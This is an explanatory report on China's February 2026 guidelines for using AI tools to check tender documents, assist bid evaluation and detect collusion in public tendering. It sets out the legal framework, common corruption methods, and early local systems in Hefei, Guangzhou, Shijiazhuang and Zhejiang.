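# China's 2026 guidelines on using AI against corruption in public bidding

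## Public tendering in China, how it is corrupted, and the campaign against it

In public tendering, companies compete for contracts. A public body or state-owned firm, the tenderer, announces the work it wants and the rules for choosing among offers. Companies, the bidders, submit sealed offers, and a panel of mostly outside experts evaluates them. China requires tendering for construction projects above a set size that use state money, and officials and companies have found ways to corrupt every stage of it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, coordinates tendering policy. On 10 February 2026, it and seven other agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on Accelerating the Promotion and Application of AI in Tendering and Bidding. These guidelines call for AI tools throughout the process.

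### Two laws for public buying

The rest of this section relies mostly on 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国招标投标法* (1999), the Tendering and Bidding Law. The Standing Committee of the national legislature passed it in 1999 and amended it in 2017, and NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国招标投标法(修订草案)* (2026) gives the text of a draft revision. The law requires tendering for three kinds of construction project: large infrastructure and utilities that affect the public, projects with state funding, and projects with foreign loans or aid. The requirement also covers surveying, design, site supervision and important equipment for these projects. The threshold for building work is 4 million yuan, somewhat over half a million US dollars.

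The separate Government Procurement Law (全国人大常委会, *中华人民共和国政府采购法*, 2002) covers goods, works and services that state organs, public institutions and public organisations buy with budget money, if the item is in an official catalogue or costs more than a set limit. It does not list state-owned companies among the buyers. Both laws cover building work, but the Government Procurement Law places works that go out to tender under the Tendering and Bidding Law.

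A public hospital can therefore be subject to both the Tendering and Bidding Law and the Government Procurement Law. The first covers the construction of a new wing. It also covers the lifts, because 国务院's *中华人民共和国招标投标法实施条例*, the State Council's implementing regulations, treat equipment that a building cannot function without as part of the project. The second covers desks and office computers, and if the hospital buys them by tender, it follows the Finance Ministry's own rules, 财政部's *政府采购货物和服务招标投标管理办法*.

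### One contract from plan to finished road

Suppose a county's state-owned construction company wants a road that will cost about 10 million yuan. It first needs project approval and a source of funding. Under 国家发展改革委's *招标人主体责任履行指引* (2025), a set of rules on tenderers' duties in force since 1 January 2026, it must also research the market, decide whether to divide the work into lots, and set a timetable.

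The company then writes the tender document, or hires a tendering agent, a commercial intermediary, to write it. This text states the technical requirements, the qualifications a bidder must have, the scoring rules and the main contract terms. It may not name a particular supplier or contain anything that favours or shuts out a bidder. The company publishes a notice, and bidders get at least 20 days to respond. (In the less common invited tender, it approaches at least three chosen companies instead.)

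Each bidder submits a bid with its price, qualifications and technical plan. For building work, the bid must also include the CVs of the project manager and main technical staff. The tenderer keeps the bids unopened until the deadline, and must restart the tender if fewer than three arrive. At the deadline it opens them in public, with all bidders invited, and staff read out each bidder's name and price.

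A review committee evaluates the bids. The Tendering and Bidding Law requires the committee to have an odd number of members, at least five, and at least two thirds of them must be technical or economic experts. The others represent the tenderer. An expert needs eight years in the field and a senior professional title, or equivalent expertise. The tenderer chooses experts from lists that central or provincial departments keep, or from a tendering agent's database. It may draw them at random from those in the relevant specialism for an ordinary project, or pick them directly for a special one. Nobody with an interest in a bidder may sit on the committee.

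The random draw is meant to keep bidders from knowing in advance whom to approach. It only helps if the names stay secret, and the law requires secrecy until the result is decided. This period can be long, because under 国家计委's *评标委员会和评标方法暂行规定* (2001), the older rules on review committees, the tenderer normally settles the membership before the bids are opened.

The committee scores the bids against the criteria in the tender document. It can ask a bidder to clarify an unclear passage but cannot let the bidder change the substance of its offer. Depending on the rules set at the start, the winner is either the bid that best meets a combined set of criteria or the one with the lowest evaluated price that is not below cost. The committee then sends the tenderer a written report recommending candidates, and each member is personally responsible for his or her opinion.

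The tenderer chooses the winner unless it has authorised the committee to do so. The 2026 rules on tenderers' duties require it to read the committee's report first and send it back if, for example, one score is far out of line. Losing bidders can object while the candidates' names are on public display. The tenderer and the winner sign a contract within 30 days of the award notice. During construction the winner may subcontract secondary parts of the work with consent, but it may not sell the project on. If the winner asks for a price change of more than 10 per cent, the tenderer must review the whole performance of the contract. The tenderer must keep the full file for at least 15 years.

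Under the State Council's regulations, government departments supervise tenders in their own industries. Transport departments supervise transport tenders, for example, and water departments supervise water projects, while the local development and reform department coordinates. The trading centre, a local public body, runs the electronic platform and the rooms where tenders take place, and it holds the records. It may not be subordinate to the supervising departments or operate for profit, and it takes no part in the scoring.

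### Where the corruption enters

Wang Conghu, a professor of public administration at Renmin University of China, has studied procurement and tendering for more than twenty years. In *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), an interview with the news site ifeng (凤凰网), he says that a project is worth tens or hundreds of millions of yuan and that winning one can keep a construction firm in business for another year or more. He adds that many people handle a project between its approval and the award of the contract, and that each of them can sway the result.

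Some buyers avoid competitive bidding altogether by splitting a project into smaller contracts. In Wugang, a city in Hunan province, a state-owned firm commissioned the northern and southern service lanes of one road as two contracts, worth roughly 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan, each below the 4-million-yuan threshold for mandatory tendering. Both contracts were for the same type of work in the same place, with money from the same source. The discipline authorities have placed three people under investigation, including the firm's chairman and its general manager.

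When a tender does go ahead, the typical abuse in Wang's account is the tailor-made tender document. He compares it to looking for a spouse by listing height, weight, house and car. Setting requirements is legitimate, but in these cases the tenderer already has a company in mind and copies its qualifications, track record and technical parameters into the conditions, so only that company can win even though anyone may bid. This is hard to police because each condition can look reasonable on its own.

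Leaks also give some bidders an unfair advantage. A bidder that learns the technical parameters early has more time to prepare than its rivals, and one that learns who else has collected the tender document knows whom to pay off. 新华网's *湖南通报5起招标投标领域腐败问题典型案例* (2026), a notice from Hunan's discipline authorities, describes a former deputy head of Hanshou county who passed technical parameters to favoured companies in exchange for large sums. A court sentenced him to ten years and three months in prison. In another of the five cases, according to the notice, the manager of a district investment company colluded with the tendering agent to tailor the tender conditions to a chosen firm.

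Bid-rigging, a secret agreement among bidders or between a bidder and the tenderer on who will win, has become a trade. 刘 (2026), in *串通投标事件频发背后*, an investigation for China National Radio, describes a ring that police in Nanxian county, Hunan, broke up in 2023. Four partners with industry experience invested equal amounts and obtained the right to bid in the name of eight building companies from other provinces. The partners, who did no construction themselves, entered several of these companies in the same road and water tenders, wrote the bid documents, and adjusted the gaps between the prices so that the chosen client won. The contracts involved totalled 3 billion yuan. According to the ring's leader, Liu Weipeng, a cover bid (an offer meant to lose) earned a fee of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan on a project worth millions, and 15,000 to 20,000 on one worth tens of millions.

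Rural roads and small water works attract bid-rigging rings because the government pays on time, the engineering is simple, and so many firms meet the entry conditions that a single tender can draw more than a hundred bidders. A police officer in Anhui told 刘 that the cover bids look careful and compliant, and that nobody could identify them from the paperwork alone.

The experts are the next target. Drawing them at random offers less protection than it seems to in small fields, where experts and suppliers already know each other. Wang's examples are broadcasting equipment and advanced medical instruments. Even if the bid documents hide the companies' names, an experienced reviewer may recognise a firm from its parameters or construction plan. In Jiangshan, Zhejiang province, investigators found 500,000 yuan in payments linked to the scoring of one street-lighting contract.

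Contracts can also be sold after they are awarded. In one of the Hunan cases, the head of the Xupu county water bureau worked with contractors to rig tenders for water projects, then sold the projects to builders without the required qualifications. This form of corruption perhaps matters most to the people who later use the dyke or the bridge.

Many of these abuses involve an official who intervenes. According to the authorities, the former head of Hunan's construction tendering office did so by putting in a word for particular companies. *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026), a report in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), counts nearly 40 officials appointed by the central leadership who received Party or administrative punishment between January and November 2026 in cases involving project contracts. One business owner told the magazine that tenderers talk to likely bidders before the formal tender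 begins, and that some leading officials make their deals then. If so, the tender file contains no evidence of much of the corruption.

Bribes have also become harder to see. Wang says few companies now hand over cash at the time of the deal. Instead, companies pay three or five years later, or give the official a shareholding in a relative's name. In one case the ifeng article cites, a county deputy Party secretary had his nephew pretend to invest 760,000 yuan in a project. The nephew soon got the money back, followed by 2 million yuan in "profits".

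### What the law threatens

The Tendering and Bidding Law attaches an administrative penalty to each of these practices, and most of the fines are small.

| Conduct | Administrative penalty |
|---|---|
| Splitting a project to avoid tendering | Possible fine of 0.5–1% of the contract value |
| Unreasonable conditions that exclude bidders | Order to correct; possible fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan |
| Leaks by the tenderer | Warning; possible fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan; void award if the leak affected the result |
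| Bid-rigging, or bribing the tenderer or committee | Void award; fine of 0.5–1% of the contract value; confiscation of illegal gains; in serious cases a public ban of one to two years, up to loss of the business licence |
| Collusion or leaks by a tendering agent | Fine of 50,000–250,000 yuan; in serious cases a ban of one to two years |
| Experts who take bribes or leak the evaluation | Warning; confiscation; possible fine of 3,000–50,000 yuan; permanent exclusion from review committees for compulsory tenders |
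| Selling on a contract | Void transfer; fine of 0.5–1% of the amount transferred |

On the 10-million-yuan road, a company that rigged the tender would face a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the managers responsible would each be fined a further 5 to 10 per cent of that sum. If Liu Weipeng's prices are per company, five cover bids would cost 75,000 to 100,000 yuan, about as much as the company's fine. The company should worry more about losing the contract, the ban and criminal prosecution. Article 223 of the Criminal Law sets a maximum of three years in prison for serious bid-rigging, and prosecutors can often add other charges. *最高检发布依法惩治串通招投标犯罪典型案例* (荔城检察, 2023) includes one model case that involved 11 companies and 30 people, and another that combined bid-rigging with bribery and the misuse of personal data. Officials who take money risk much longer sentences. The three Hunan officials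 whose sentences appear in the notice received between eight years and a little over thirteen.

Bid-rigging cases grew by about 50 per cent in 2025, while criminal cases overall fell by 12.8 per cent, according to Supreme People's Court figures that Li and Caldwell cite in *Enhanced enforcement against bid rigging in China*. These figures measure enforcement, so the rise could mean either that companies are rigging more tenders or that more of the rigging is reaching the courts.

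### Why most tenders went unexamined

Penalties deter only if someone finds the offence. By law, bidders and other interested parties may raise objections with the tenderer or complain to the supervising department, and the 2026 rules on tenderers' duties still list random checks and complaints as the ways departments review awards. Wang told 凤凰网 that regulators used to depend largely on complaints, opening a file on a project only after someone reported it.

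Complaints are unlikely to expose a well-organised ring, because the losing bidders, who are best placed to notice the fraud, have been paid to lose and have little reason to report it. An honest bidder outside the ring sees only that it lost. Li and Caldwell report that Hunan now pays informants up to 100,000 yuan per case, which suggests that the authorities badly need insiders to talk.

The volume of paper made spot checks difficult. Before tendering went electronic, the bids for a large project could fill a truck. Wang's research team saw trading centres that had set aside rooms for them, and volumes thicker than a dictionary stored in basements. Retrieving the papers for one project took three to five days, sometimes more than a week, and other departments held the approvals, contracts and construction records. Hubei province's new supervision system has screened 66,935 tendered projects.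 Retrieving the papers for that many projects by hand, at three days each, would take one official about 800 working years, not counting the time to read them.

Checking a single file may also miss fraud, because five companies bidding and one winning is what an honest tender looks like too. The pattern shows only when someone compares ten years of tenders and finds the same five companies bidding and the same one winning. Police in Hunan add that many cases surface years late, when evidence is hard to find.

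There is also a less technical reason. Three of the five officials in the Hunan notice had run bodies that helped oversee tenders: the provincial construction tendering office, a prefecture's development and reform commission, and a county water bureau. A company with a grievance in their territory would have had to complain to one of these officials or to a subordinate.

### The Party's anti-corruption body takes up tendering

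The supervising departments can fine companies, but they are poorly placed to pursue powerful officials, who are mostly Party members. That is the job of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the Communist Party's disciplinary body (Xinhua, *CPC calls for reinforced anti-corruption efforts during 15th Five-Year Plan period*, 2026). The CCDI and its state counterpart, the National Supervisory Commission, head a nationwide system of local commissions that investigate officials, punish them under Party rules and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. In 2025 the system opened 1.012 million cases and punished 983,000 people.

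Each January the CCDI holds a plenary session that sets the year's tasks. Zhuang Deshui, a public policy researcher at Peking University, told 中国新闻周刊 that departments then draw up their own measures from the session's communiqué, so a field's appearance there brings staff and attention. Tendering appeared in the tasks for both 2024 and 2025. At the January 2025 session, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, called for victory in a "tough, protracted and all-out battle" against corruption (Xinhua, *Xi stresses winning tough, protracted and all-out battle against corruption*, 2025). The session's communiqué called the situation grave and complex (Xinhua, *CPC calls for confidence, perseverance in fight against corruption*, 2025).

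AI entered the tendering campaign at the next session, on 12–14 January 2026, though it is unclear in which document. China Newsweek attributes the sentence on AI in tendering to the communiqué, but the full text, reprinted in *院级党组织党委会会议“第一议题”学习参考材料* (2026), does not contain it. The communiqué lists tendering among the priority fields, alongside finance, state-owned enterprises, energy and others, and mentions technology only in general terms. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) likewise reports a general emphasis on digital supervision and on keeping the use of technology within the law.

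The sentence is in the longer work report that Li Xi, head of the CCDI, delivered on the opening day and that the session approved. The report, in *清风物语* (2026), calls for big-data oversight and AI applications in "key fields such as tendering", and elsewhere for digital algorithms to help assess leads and handle cases. It does not specify which tools to use or who should run them. Four weeks later, the NDRC and its seven partner agencies issued the guidelines.

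## What the February 2026 guidelines require

The guidelines list 20 priority uses for AI in tendering and set targets for the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. They are policy, not law, so their effect depends on how ministries, provinces and cities implement them. Several cities had working AI tools before the guidelines came out.

### Eight agencies, without the Finance Ministry

Eight bodies issued the guidelines, according to *新法规目录*, Han Kun Law Offices' monthly list of new rules (2026). They are the NDRC, six ministries (industry and information technology, housing and urban-rural development, transport, water resources, agriculture and rural affairs, and commerce) and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the largest state companies. The same eight issued the rules on tenderers' duties in October 2025.

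The Finance Ministry, which has its own rules for buying goods and services, did not sign the guidelines. They therefore probably apply mainly to tenders under the Tendering and Bidding Law, which would include building a hospital wing but perhaps not buying its desks. Trivium China's *China to reform government procurement with AI* (2026) uses the term "government procurement" more loosely than Chinese law does. The CCDI did not sign the guidelines either, although it had called for AI in tendering in its January work report.

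The guidelines are "implementation opinions", which rank below laws, State Council regulations and the formal rules that ministries issue by order. The 2012 regulations on official documents define an opinion as a text that offers views on an important question and ways of handling it. Chinese lawyers class such texts as normative documents. The Administrative Penalty Law bars normative documents from creating penalties, so nobody can fine a trading centre or a bidder merely for ignoring the guidelines. A company that sues over an administrative decision may also ask the court to examine the normative document on which the decision was based. If a department excluded a bidder based only on the guidelines, the bidder would have a strong argument against the decision.

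The wording also seems soft, as Trivium China describes a long list of "encouraged" uses. Zhu (2026), in *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness*, writes that China has "required" wide use of AI in tendering by the end of the year, but "required" is too strong for a document of this rank.

An opinion can still put considerable pressure on local officials. For example, Nanjing's plan (*南京市贯彻落实…实施方案*) for carrying out an earlier State Council opinion on tendering divides the opinion into numbered tasks and lists the responsible departments and a timetable after each one. One task requires the city to evaluate tendering rules that have been in force for more than three years, then amend, repeal or otherwise deal with them. Five sets of offices share this task, including the development and reform commission, the data bureau and the finance bureau. Officials whose office is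 listed after a task have to show results, whatever the legal rank of the original document. The February guidelines probably put pressure on local officials in the same way. The eight agencies addressed the rules on tenderers' duties to their provincial counterparts and to the centrally owned companies.

### Two earlier State Council documents

In May 2024, the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the opinion that Nanjing was carrying out. It covered the whole tendering market, and AI was a small part of the document. The summary on gov.cn, the central government's website, mentions the rights of tenderers, standards for tendering agents, better evaluation methods and closer management of experts. It also mentions combining tendering with big data, cloud computing, AI and blockchain.

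The 2024 opinion was enough for local bodies to start work. In 2025 the Beijing Economic Information Center cited it in *数智化招标投标大模型场景创新需求*, a notice seeking partners for a tendering model. The centre offered tendering rules, standards, related data and technical support. It wanted a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to read and write) that would draw on a specialist knowledge base. The notice mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and uses them to write its answer. This suits tendering because an answer is of little use unless it is based on current rules.

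The other document is the State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, which encourages faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. The plan also covers the supply of data, computing power and trained people. According to *China Issues New Guidelines to Accelerate AI Adoption in Bidding and Tendering* (Werner, 2026), officials presented the February guidelines as part of this strategy. The guidelines are therefore part of a reform of tendering and a national drive to find uses for AI, as well as the anti-corruption campaign. This helps explain why so much of the text has little to do with corruption.

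### What the tools are for

The figure of 20 uses comes from *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”* (Chen Zeyun, 2026), a newspaper report on Guangzhou's system. Werner describes the main uses in three groups: preparing, running and supervising a tender.

Local systems show more clearly what such tools take in and produce. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) covers Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Xie Chuchu's *AI+“双盲”，企业点赞“很阳光”* (2026) covers Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei. Ji Wenlei's *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (2026) describes the system for water projects in Zhejiang province.

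| Stage | Use | What a local tool takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Drafting tender documents | Details of the project and a stock of model texts (planned in Shijiazhuang) | A suitable model text and help with the drafting |
| Preparation | Checking tender documents | The draft, before the notice goes out (Guangzhou) | A report on unlawful, biased or exclusionary clauses |
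| Running the tender | Opening bids | The opening session itself (planned in Shijiazhuang) | Scheduling, guidance for participants and warnings of anything abnormal |
| Running the tender | Supporting evaluation | Bid documents and the objective criteria (Shijiazhuang) | A first result on each point, with a link to the page behind it |
| Running the tender | Detecting collusion | The bid documents of competing companies (Hefei) | An alert listing matching passages, images and typing errors |
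| Supervision | Finding irregular patterns | Prices and other data from many projects (Guangzhou) | Alerts based on more than 80 risk indicators |
| Supervision | Profiling experts | The gap between an expert's scores and the AI's assessment (Zhejiang) | Material for supervisors and for the expert's credit record |

Werner's summary also covers market analysis before a tender, help with selecting experts, analysis of credit data and support for handling complaints. Bidders may use AI too. Werner lists them among those who remain legally responsible for their decisions, because under the guidelines the tools' role is only advisory.

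The same use in the guidelines can cover quite different software. For example, the city of Shijiazhuang and Zhejiang province can both report that they have AI-assisted evaluation. Shijiazhuang's system checks 18 objective points, such as whether a business licence is valid, and spots grounds for rejecting a bid. The experts evaluating bids also have an assistant that answers questions about tendering law. Zhejiang's system goes further and comments on the technical plan, where there is no single right answer.

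### "Human-like" reasoning

The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* quotes a requirement that the tools have "human-like" reasoning ability so they can generate recommendations. The phrase is vague, but it makes sense when compared with the software trading centres already had.

Older tools apply fixed tests, such as checking whether two bids came from the same internet address. Xinhua reports that sophisticated cheats easily get round this check. Fixed tests are also of little use against a tender document tailored to favour one bidder, because it may contain no forbidden words. Somebody has to read the document and judge whether the job needs the qualifications it demands. Language models can attempt this and give reasons for an official to check, which is probably all that "human-like" means.

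Even this takes a lot of preparation. Zhejiang's water department started from Qwen (通义千问), a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A specialist told Ji that such a model works from the literal meaning of a text, so it may look in the wrong part of a bid document or be unable to judge a point that the bidder covers in one sentence. More than 30 water engineers spent about half a year marking up examples to teach the system where each point appears and what counts as covering it well. They produced nearly 200,000 items of training material and more than 2,000 review rules, so much of the finished system's reasoning was written in advance by the engineers.

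### From an alert to an investigation

The systems should also "dig for clues to suspected bid-rigging" and supply them for the authorities' reference, according to a passage quoted by The Standard. In Chinese enforcement practice, a clue (线索) is a lead that investigators have to verify before they open a case. The systems' output is therefore an alert and does not by itself establish bid-rigging.

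Werner reports that the guidelines aim at "one-network governance", a model that links administrative, disciplinary and judicial oversight. The response to a finding depends largely on who receives it. For example, if a system finds that five bids for a county road share the same odd phrases, the transport department could fine the companies. If the case looks criminal, it belongs with the police, and if an official seems to have helped the companies collude, the local discipline commission also has an interest.

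The link to outside investigators may be the document's most important provision against corruption. An alert that goes only to the supervising department is of little use if the head of that department is the corrupt official, as in some of the Hunan cases. The link helps if the alert reaches investigators without that official's consent, which depends on how each province sets up its system.

### Data, models and suppliers

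Werner reports that the guidelines encourage local governments to improve their data, build shared datasets and update their models regularly. Sharing matters because rings like the one in Nanxian county bid through companies from other provinces, and a system that holds only one county's tenders would have no record of those companies' conduct in their home provinces.

The leading cities have built their own large datasets. Guangzhou has gathered more than 263 million records on project approvals, transactions and supervision, according to Chen. Hefei's developers trained their model on 290 legal documents and 82.9 terabytes of data, including past tenders, Xinhua reports.

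In July 2026, the NDRC and seven other departments issued interim measures on credit management in tendering, which provide a firmer basis for sharing information and take effect on 1 January 2027. "Credit" here means an official record of good or bad conduct. Wei Yukun (2026), in *事关招标投标领域信用管理 多部门作出部署*, reports that the measures define what counts as credit information and set time limits for collecting it. They cover tenderers, bidders, tendering agents and experts. A tendering agent with any of seven kinds of serious misconduct on its record, such as bid-rigging or bribing experts, may not take on further tenders. The NDRC also plans a national data standard and links between the credit platform, the trading platforms and the supervising departments' systems. Without a common standard, a tool in one province may be unable to match a company with its record in another.

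The guidelines leave room for commercial suppliers alongside government coordination. Hefei's trading centre developed its model with iFLYTEK, a Chinese AI company, and Zhejiang's water department worked with the province's data bureau and the Qianjiang Laboratory. A day after the guidelines came out, a broker's note in Stock News' *GLMS Securities* predicted gains for companies that already sell AI for procurement.

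This variety of systems fits poorly with another official text, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the NDRC itself issued with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The 2025 guidelines warn government agencies against adopting models indiscriminately and urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as those above them, but do not recommend particular models or explain how to choose one. In tendering, cities and individual departments have so far been the first to adopt AI, each with its own model. A province that now wants one system will have to choose among these models or start again.

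Werner lists algorithm registration, audits, and safeguards against bias and unreliable outputs as security measures. Under China's existing registration scheme, companies file details of certain algorithms with the CAC. The scheme covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so a tool that only a review committee sees might otherwise fall outside it.

Bias is a worry because companies won some past awards through bribery, and a model that learns from those awards could treat the usual winner as the best bidder. Zeng Zhen, chief engineer of Zhejiang's water design institute, told Ji that AI may undervalue an innovative plan because nothing in the historical data resembles it. An audit would have to test for both problems, because checking that the software runs securely would not reveal them.

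### How much of the text concerns corruption

English-language news reports presented the guidelines as an anti-corruption measure. The Standard linked the guidelines to Xi Jinping's purge of officials, and Zhu called them the latest step in the fight against corruption.

The guidelines' stated aims, as translated in GMT8 Press' *Eight Departments*, are to improve how tendering works, make "services and supervision" more digital, allocate public resources fairly and efficiently, and keep order in the market. The translated passage does not use the word "corruption".

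Of the eleven uses that Werner describes, drafting, market analysis, bid opening, expert selection and evaluation support mainly save work or improve service. The other six are forms of checking, but some of them also serve ordinary purposes. A compliance check, for example, will catch an honest mistake in a tender document as readily as a clause written to favor a friend. Only collusion detection, the search for irregular patterns and perhaps the profiling of experts deal mainly with deliberate cheating.

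This rough count probably understates the effect on corruption, since a tool built for speed can also limit favours. For example, software that checks every licence in the same way makes it harder for an expert to overlook a missing one. But a city could also adopt the drafting and bid-opening tools and report good progress on AI while doing nothing about its bid-rigging rings.

### Two loosely worded deadlines

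GMT8 Press gives the targets in nearly the words of the original. By the end of 2026, key uses such as checking tender documents, assisting evaluation and identifying collusion should reach full coverage in some provinces and cities. By the end of 2027, more key uses should spread nationwide, and there should be a body of experience in training models, applying them and building the mechanisms to support them. (The translation has "bid document checking", but the Chinese phrase that Ji gives, 招标文件检测, refers to the tender document.)

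The 2026 target would be easy to meet. It applies only to "some" provinces and cities, and "coverage" could mean that every tender goes through the tool or only that every trading centre has it. The 2027 target is also weaker than some reports suggest. Werner writes that nationwide expansion should be complete by then, but the target in the translated text is only to promote more uses across the country, which a province could do with a few pilot projects.

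### Progress by the autumn of 2026

| Place | Checking tender documents | Assisting evaluation | Identifying collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei | In use; about 36,000 documents since the start of 2025 | Used in a lift purchase | In use |
| Guangzhou | In use; 4,100 projects by June 2026 | In use for some construction projects | Analysis of more than 138,000 projects across the province |
| Shijiazhuang | In use | Live since 15 May 2026 | – |
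| Zhejiang, water projects | – | Trials from April 2026, province-wide rollout from September | – |

Hefei and Guangzhou have adopted all three priority uses in some form. Neither Xinhua nor Chen reports that every tender goes through all of them, and Guangzhou's evaluation tool covered only part of construction work in June. The accounts rely heavily on the officials who built or run the systems.

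Guangzhou's trading group, which runs the city's platform, told Chen in June that it had 8 uses in operation and would have 14 by the end of the year. These numbers are hard to compare with the 20 in the guidelines because the group counts its own applications and may divide them differently.

Zhejiang has the clearest plan for full coverage, but only in one industry and for one of the priority uses. Its water department aims to have AI assist the evaluation of every water-project tender by the end of 2026. Water was an odd place to start because hardly any two projects are alike. Designing a sluice gate alone involves more than 80 independent parameters. Zeng told Ji that a tool that works on such projects should be easier to copy elsewhere. It also helped that the department's own platform already held structured records of companies' past work, staff and credit, which the software could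 use to check bids.

Much of this work began before the February 2026 guidelines. Hefei developed its model in 2024, Guangzhou began redesigning its platform the same year, and Zhejiang's half-year of preparation must have started in 2025. The guidelines may have sped up these projects, but they matter more for places that had no such projects. Those places will first need records as orderly as the ones Zhejiang's water department had already collected.

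## Checking tender documents for terms that favour one bidder

Conditions tailored to one bidder can decide a tender before any bids arrive. They are easier to remove if a check finds them before the document is published. Once an unlawful condition in a compulsory tender has affected who could bid, the State Council's implementing regulations require the tenderer to correct the document and run the tender again.

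### How a neutral condition excludes rivals

Suppose 100 companies could build a 10-million-yuan county road. The tender document requires experience building a bridge at least 50 metres long, which 40 of them have. It also requires a provincial quality award, which leaves 12, and an office in the county, which leaves 4. Each condition has a plausible reason: the road crosses a river, an award suggests good work, and a local office can respond quickly to defects. Together they exclude 96 companies without naming any of them. A corrupt tenderer would probably add no more conditions, because it still needs three bids, and the favoured company can pay the others to submit losing ones.

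Technical requirements can also favour one equipment supplier. The drafter copies the dimensions and performance figures from one manufacturer's data sheet, because naming the brand would be too obvious. According to 凤凰网, Feng Jiang, an official later convicted over the Jiangshan street-lighting contract, set the purchase parameters in a 2020 project to match one company's product. He helped the company win and took more than 200,000 yuan.

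Scoring rules can favour a company without excluding anyone. If a bidder loses one point for each per cent by which its price exceeds the lowest bid, and holders of a local award get five extra points, an award holder can charge 5 per cent more than the cheapest rival and still tie. On the 10-million-yuan road, that advantage is worth about 500,000 yuan of public money.

Even the formalities can exclude companies. Requiring a cash deposit rather than a bank guarantee makes bidding harder for small firms with little spare cash. Requiring a bidder's project manager to collect the tender document in person raises costs for companies from other provinces.

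### Which rules forbid it

The Tendering and Bidding Law's general ban on favouring or shutting out bidders leaves a lot to interpretation. Under the more specific implementing regulations, conditions must suit the project's actual needs and relate to performing the contract, and they may not specify a brand, patent, place of origin or supplier. In compulsory tenders, the tenderer may not award extra points for past work or prizes from a particular region or industry.

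Checking for a brand name is easy because it only requires reading the text. The bridge requirement is harder to judge because it depends on the project. A 50-metre requirement is reasonable if the new road needs a 45-metre bridge, but excessive if it needs an 8-metre one.

The rules on tenderers' duties make the tenderer responsible for the first check. It must have a procedure for reviewing its own tender documents, which includes checking whether they exclude potential bidders and whether the qualification and scoring criteria are reasonable. A tenderer that unlawfully refuses bank guarantees is also treated as excluding bidders and faces the same penalties.

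Another set of rules, the fair competition review rules for tendering, covers the policies behind the documents. The NDRC and seven other departments issued these rules in March 2024, and they took effect on 1 May. In a fair competition review, a public body checks whether a draft policy would harm competition before adopting it. This matters because a single city policy can put the same unfair condition into hundreds of tenders.

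Under the 2024 rules, a policy may not require bidders to open a local branch, pay taxes or social insurance locally, or form a consortium with a local company. It also may not require local experience or awards, or membership of a particular industry association. Official model tender documents may not vary a bidder's score according to its ownership, size or registered address, or the origin of its products.

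The 2024 rules do not directly bind a state-owned company that writes a single tender document. A government body that acts as tenderer must review its documents with reference to them. A bidder who objects to a particular document, however, relies on the Tendering and Bidding Law and its implementing regulations. A checking tool therefore has to identify the tenderer. If it cited only the 2024 rules against a state-owned company, the company could reject the alert as legally mistaken, even if the clause broke the implementing regulations.

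### From upload to report

Press accounts of the city systems describe parts of the checking procedure. Together, they suggest that the systems first divide the document into clauses and label each one as, for example, a qualification, a technical requirement or a scoring rule.

Standard templates make these checks easier. The 2026 model document for building tenders in Huainan, a city in Anhui, has blanks for the tenderer to complete. The tenderer must in principle leave the standard instructions to bidders unchanged and list any amendments in a table. The terms it writes itself, where favouritism is most likely, are therefore in predictable places.

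The software then compares the clauses with fixed rules, each linked to a legal provision. One rule might flag brand names, and another might flag response periods shorter than 20 days. Guangzhou's platform has 137 such checkpoints and 22 "reminder points", which are presumably matters for attention rather than likely violations. Shijiazhuang has 53 rules in four groups, covering exclusion, reasonableness, legal compliance and basic requirements.

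A careful drafter can get round fixed rules. A rule that catches "the bidder must have an office in this county" may miss "the bidder must be able to reach the site within 30 minutes", which has almost the same effect.

A language model can judge the second version if it is given the clause, a description of the project and the relevant law. Thirty minutes makes sense for a contract to rescue people from broken lifts, but is hard to justify for a road-building contract. However, the model can also invent a legal basis. Xinhua reports that Hefei's developers reduce this risk by tying the model's output to specific regulations.

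The report should give the clause, the objection and the legal provision, so that a person can check all three. Wang Conghu, a Renmin University professor, told the news site ifeng (凤凰网) that a system must show the basis for its alerts because generative AI makes mistakes. Lü Qian (2026) adds in *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), that the system should keep a record of the data and reasoning behind each alert. Otherwise, an official may accept the machine's conclusion without checking it.

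Someone then has to decide whether to keep, amend or delete the clause. Software can organise this review. A September 2026 specification on Henan province's procurement website describes a fair competition review system with a drafting stage followed by first, second and final reviews. Administrators can set whether a file moves on automatically, by hand or under set conditions. The system is for policy documents, but a tender check could use the same arrangement to send serious alerts to a second reader.

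Tenderers in Shijiazhuang cannot easily skip the check, because it starts automatically when they upload their documents to the trading platform. Xie reports that this also saves work for the supervising departments.

Hunan goes further by having software propose the conditions. For a road, the tenderer enters the length, scale and other details, and the system uses official standards to work out what qualifications and experience the builder needs. Wang says this leaves less room for unreasonable conditions. But it could clash with the 2024 rules, which forbid public bodies from adopting policies that dictate to tenderers what qualifications bidders must have. Hunan probably avoids the problem if tenderers can change the proposed conditions by giving a reason.

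### The wall-repair tender in Hefei

Hefei's model flagged a qualification requirement in a tender for repairs to an outdoor wall. Xinhua reports that the model correctly identified such restrictions as generally prohibited for standard construction projects, but it does not quote the requirement or name the rule behind the alert.

That explanation resembles a 2020 notice from Anhui's housing department. The notice bars anyone inviting tenders for building and municipal works from using a company's past projects or awards as a qualification, a reason for bonus points or a condition for winning. Works that are very large or technically very complex are exempt.

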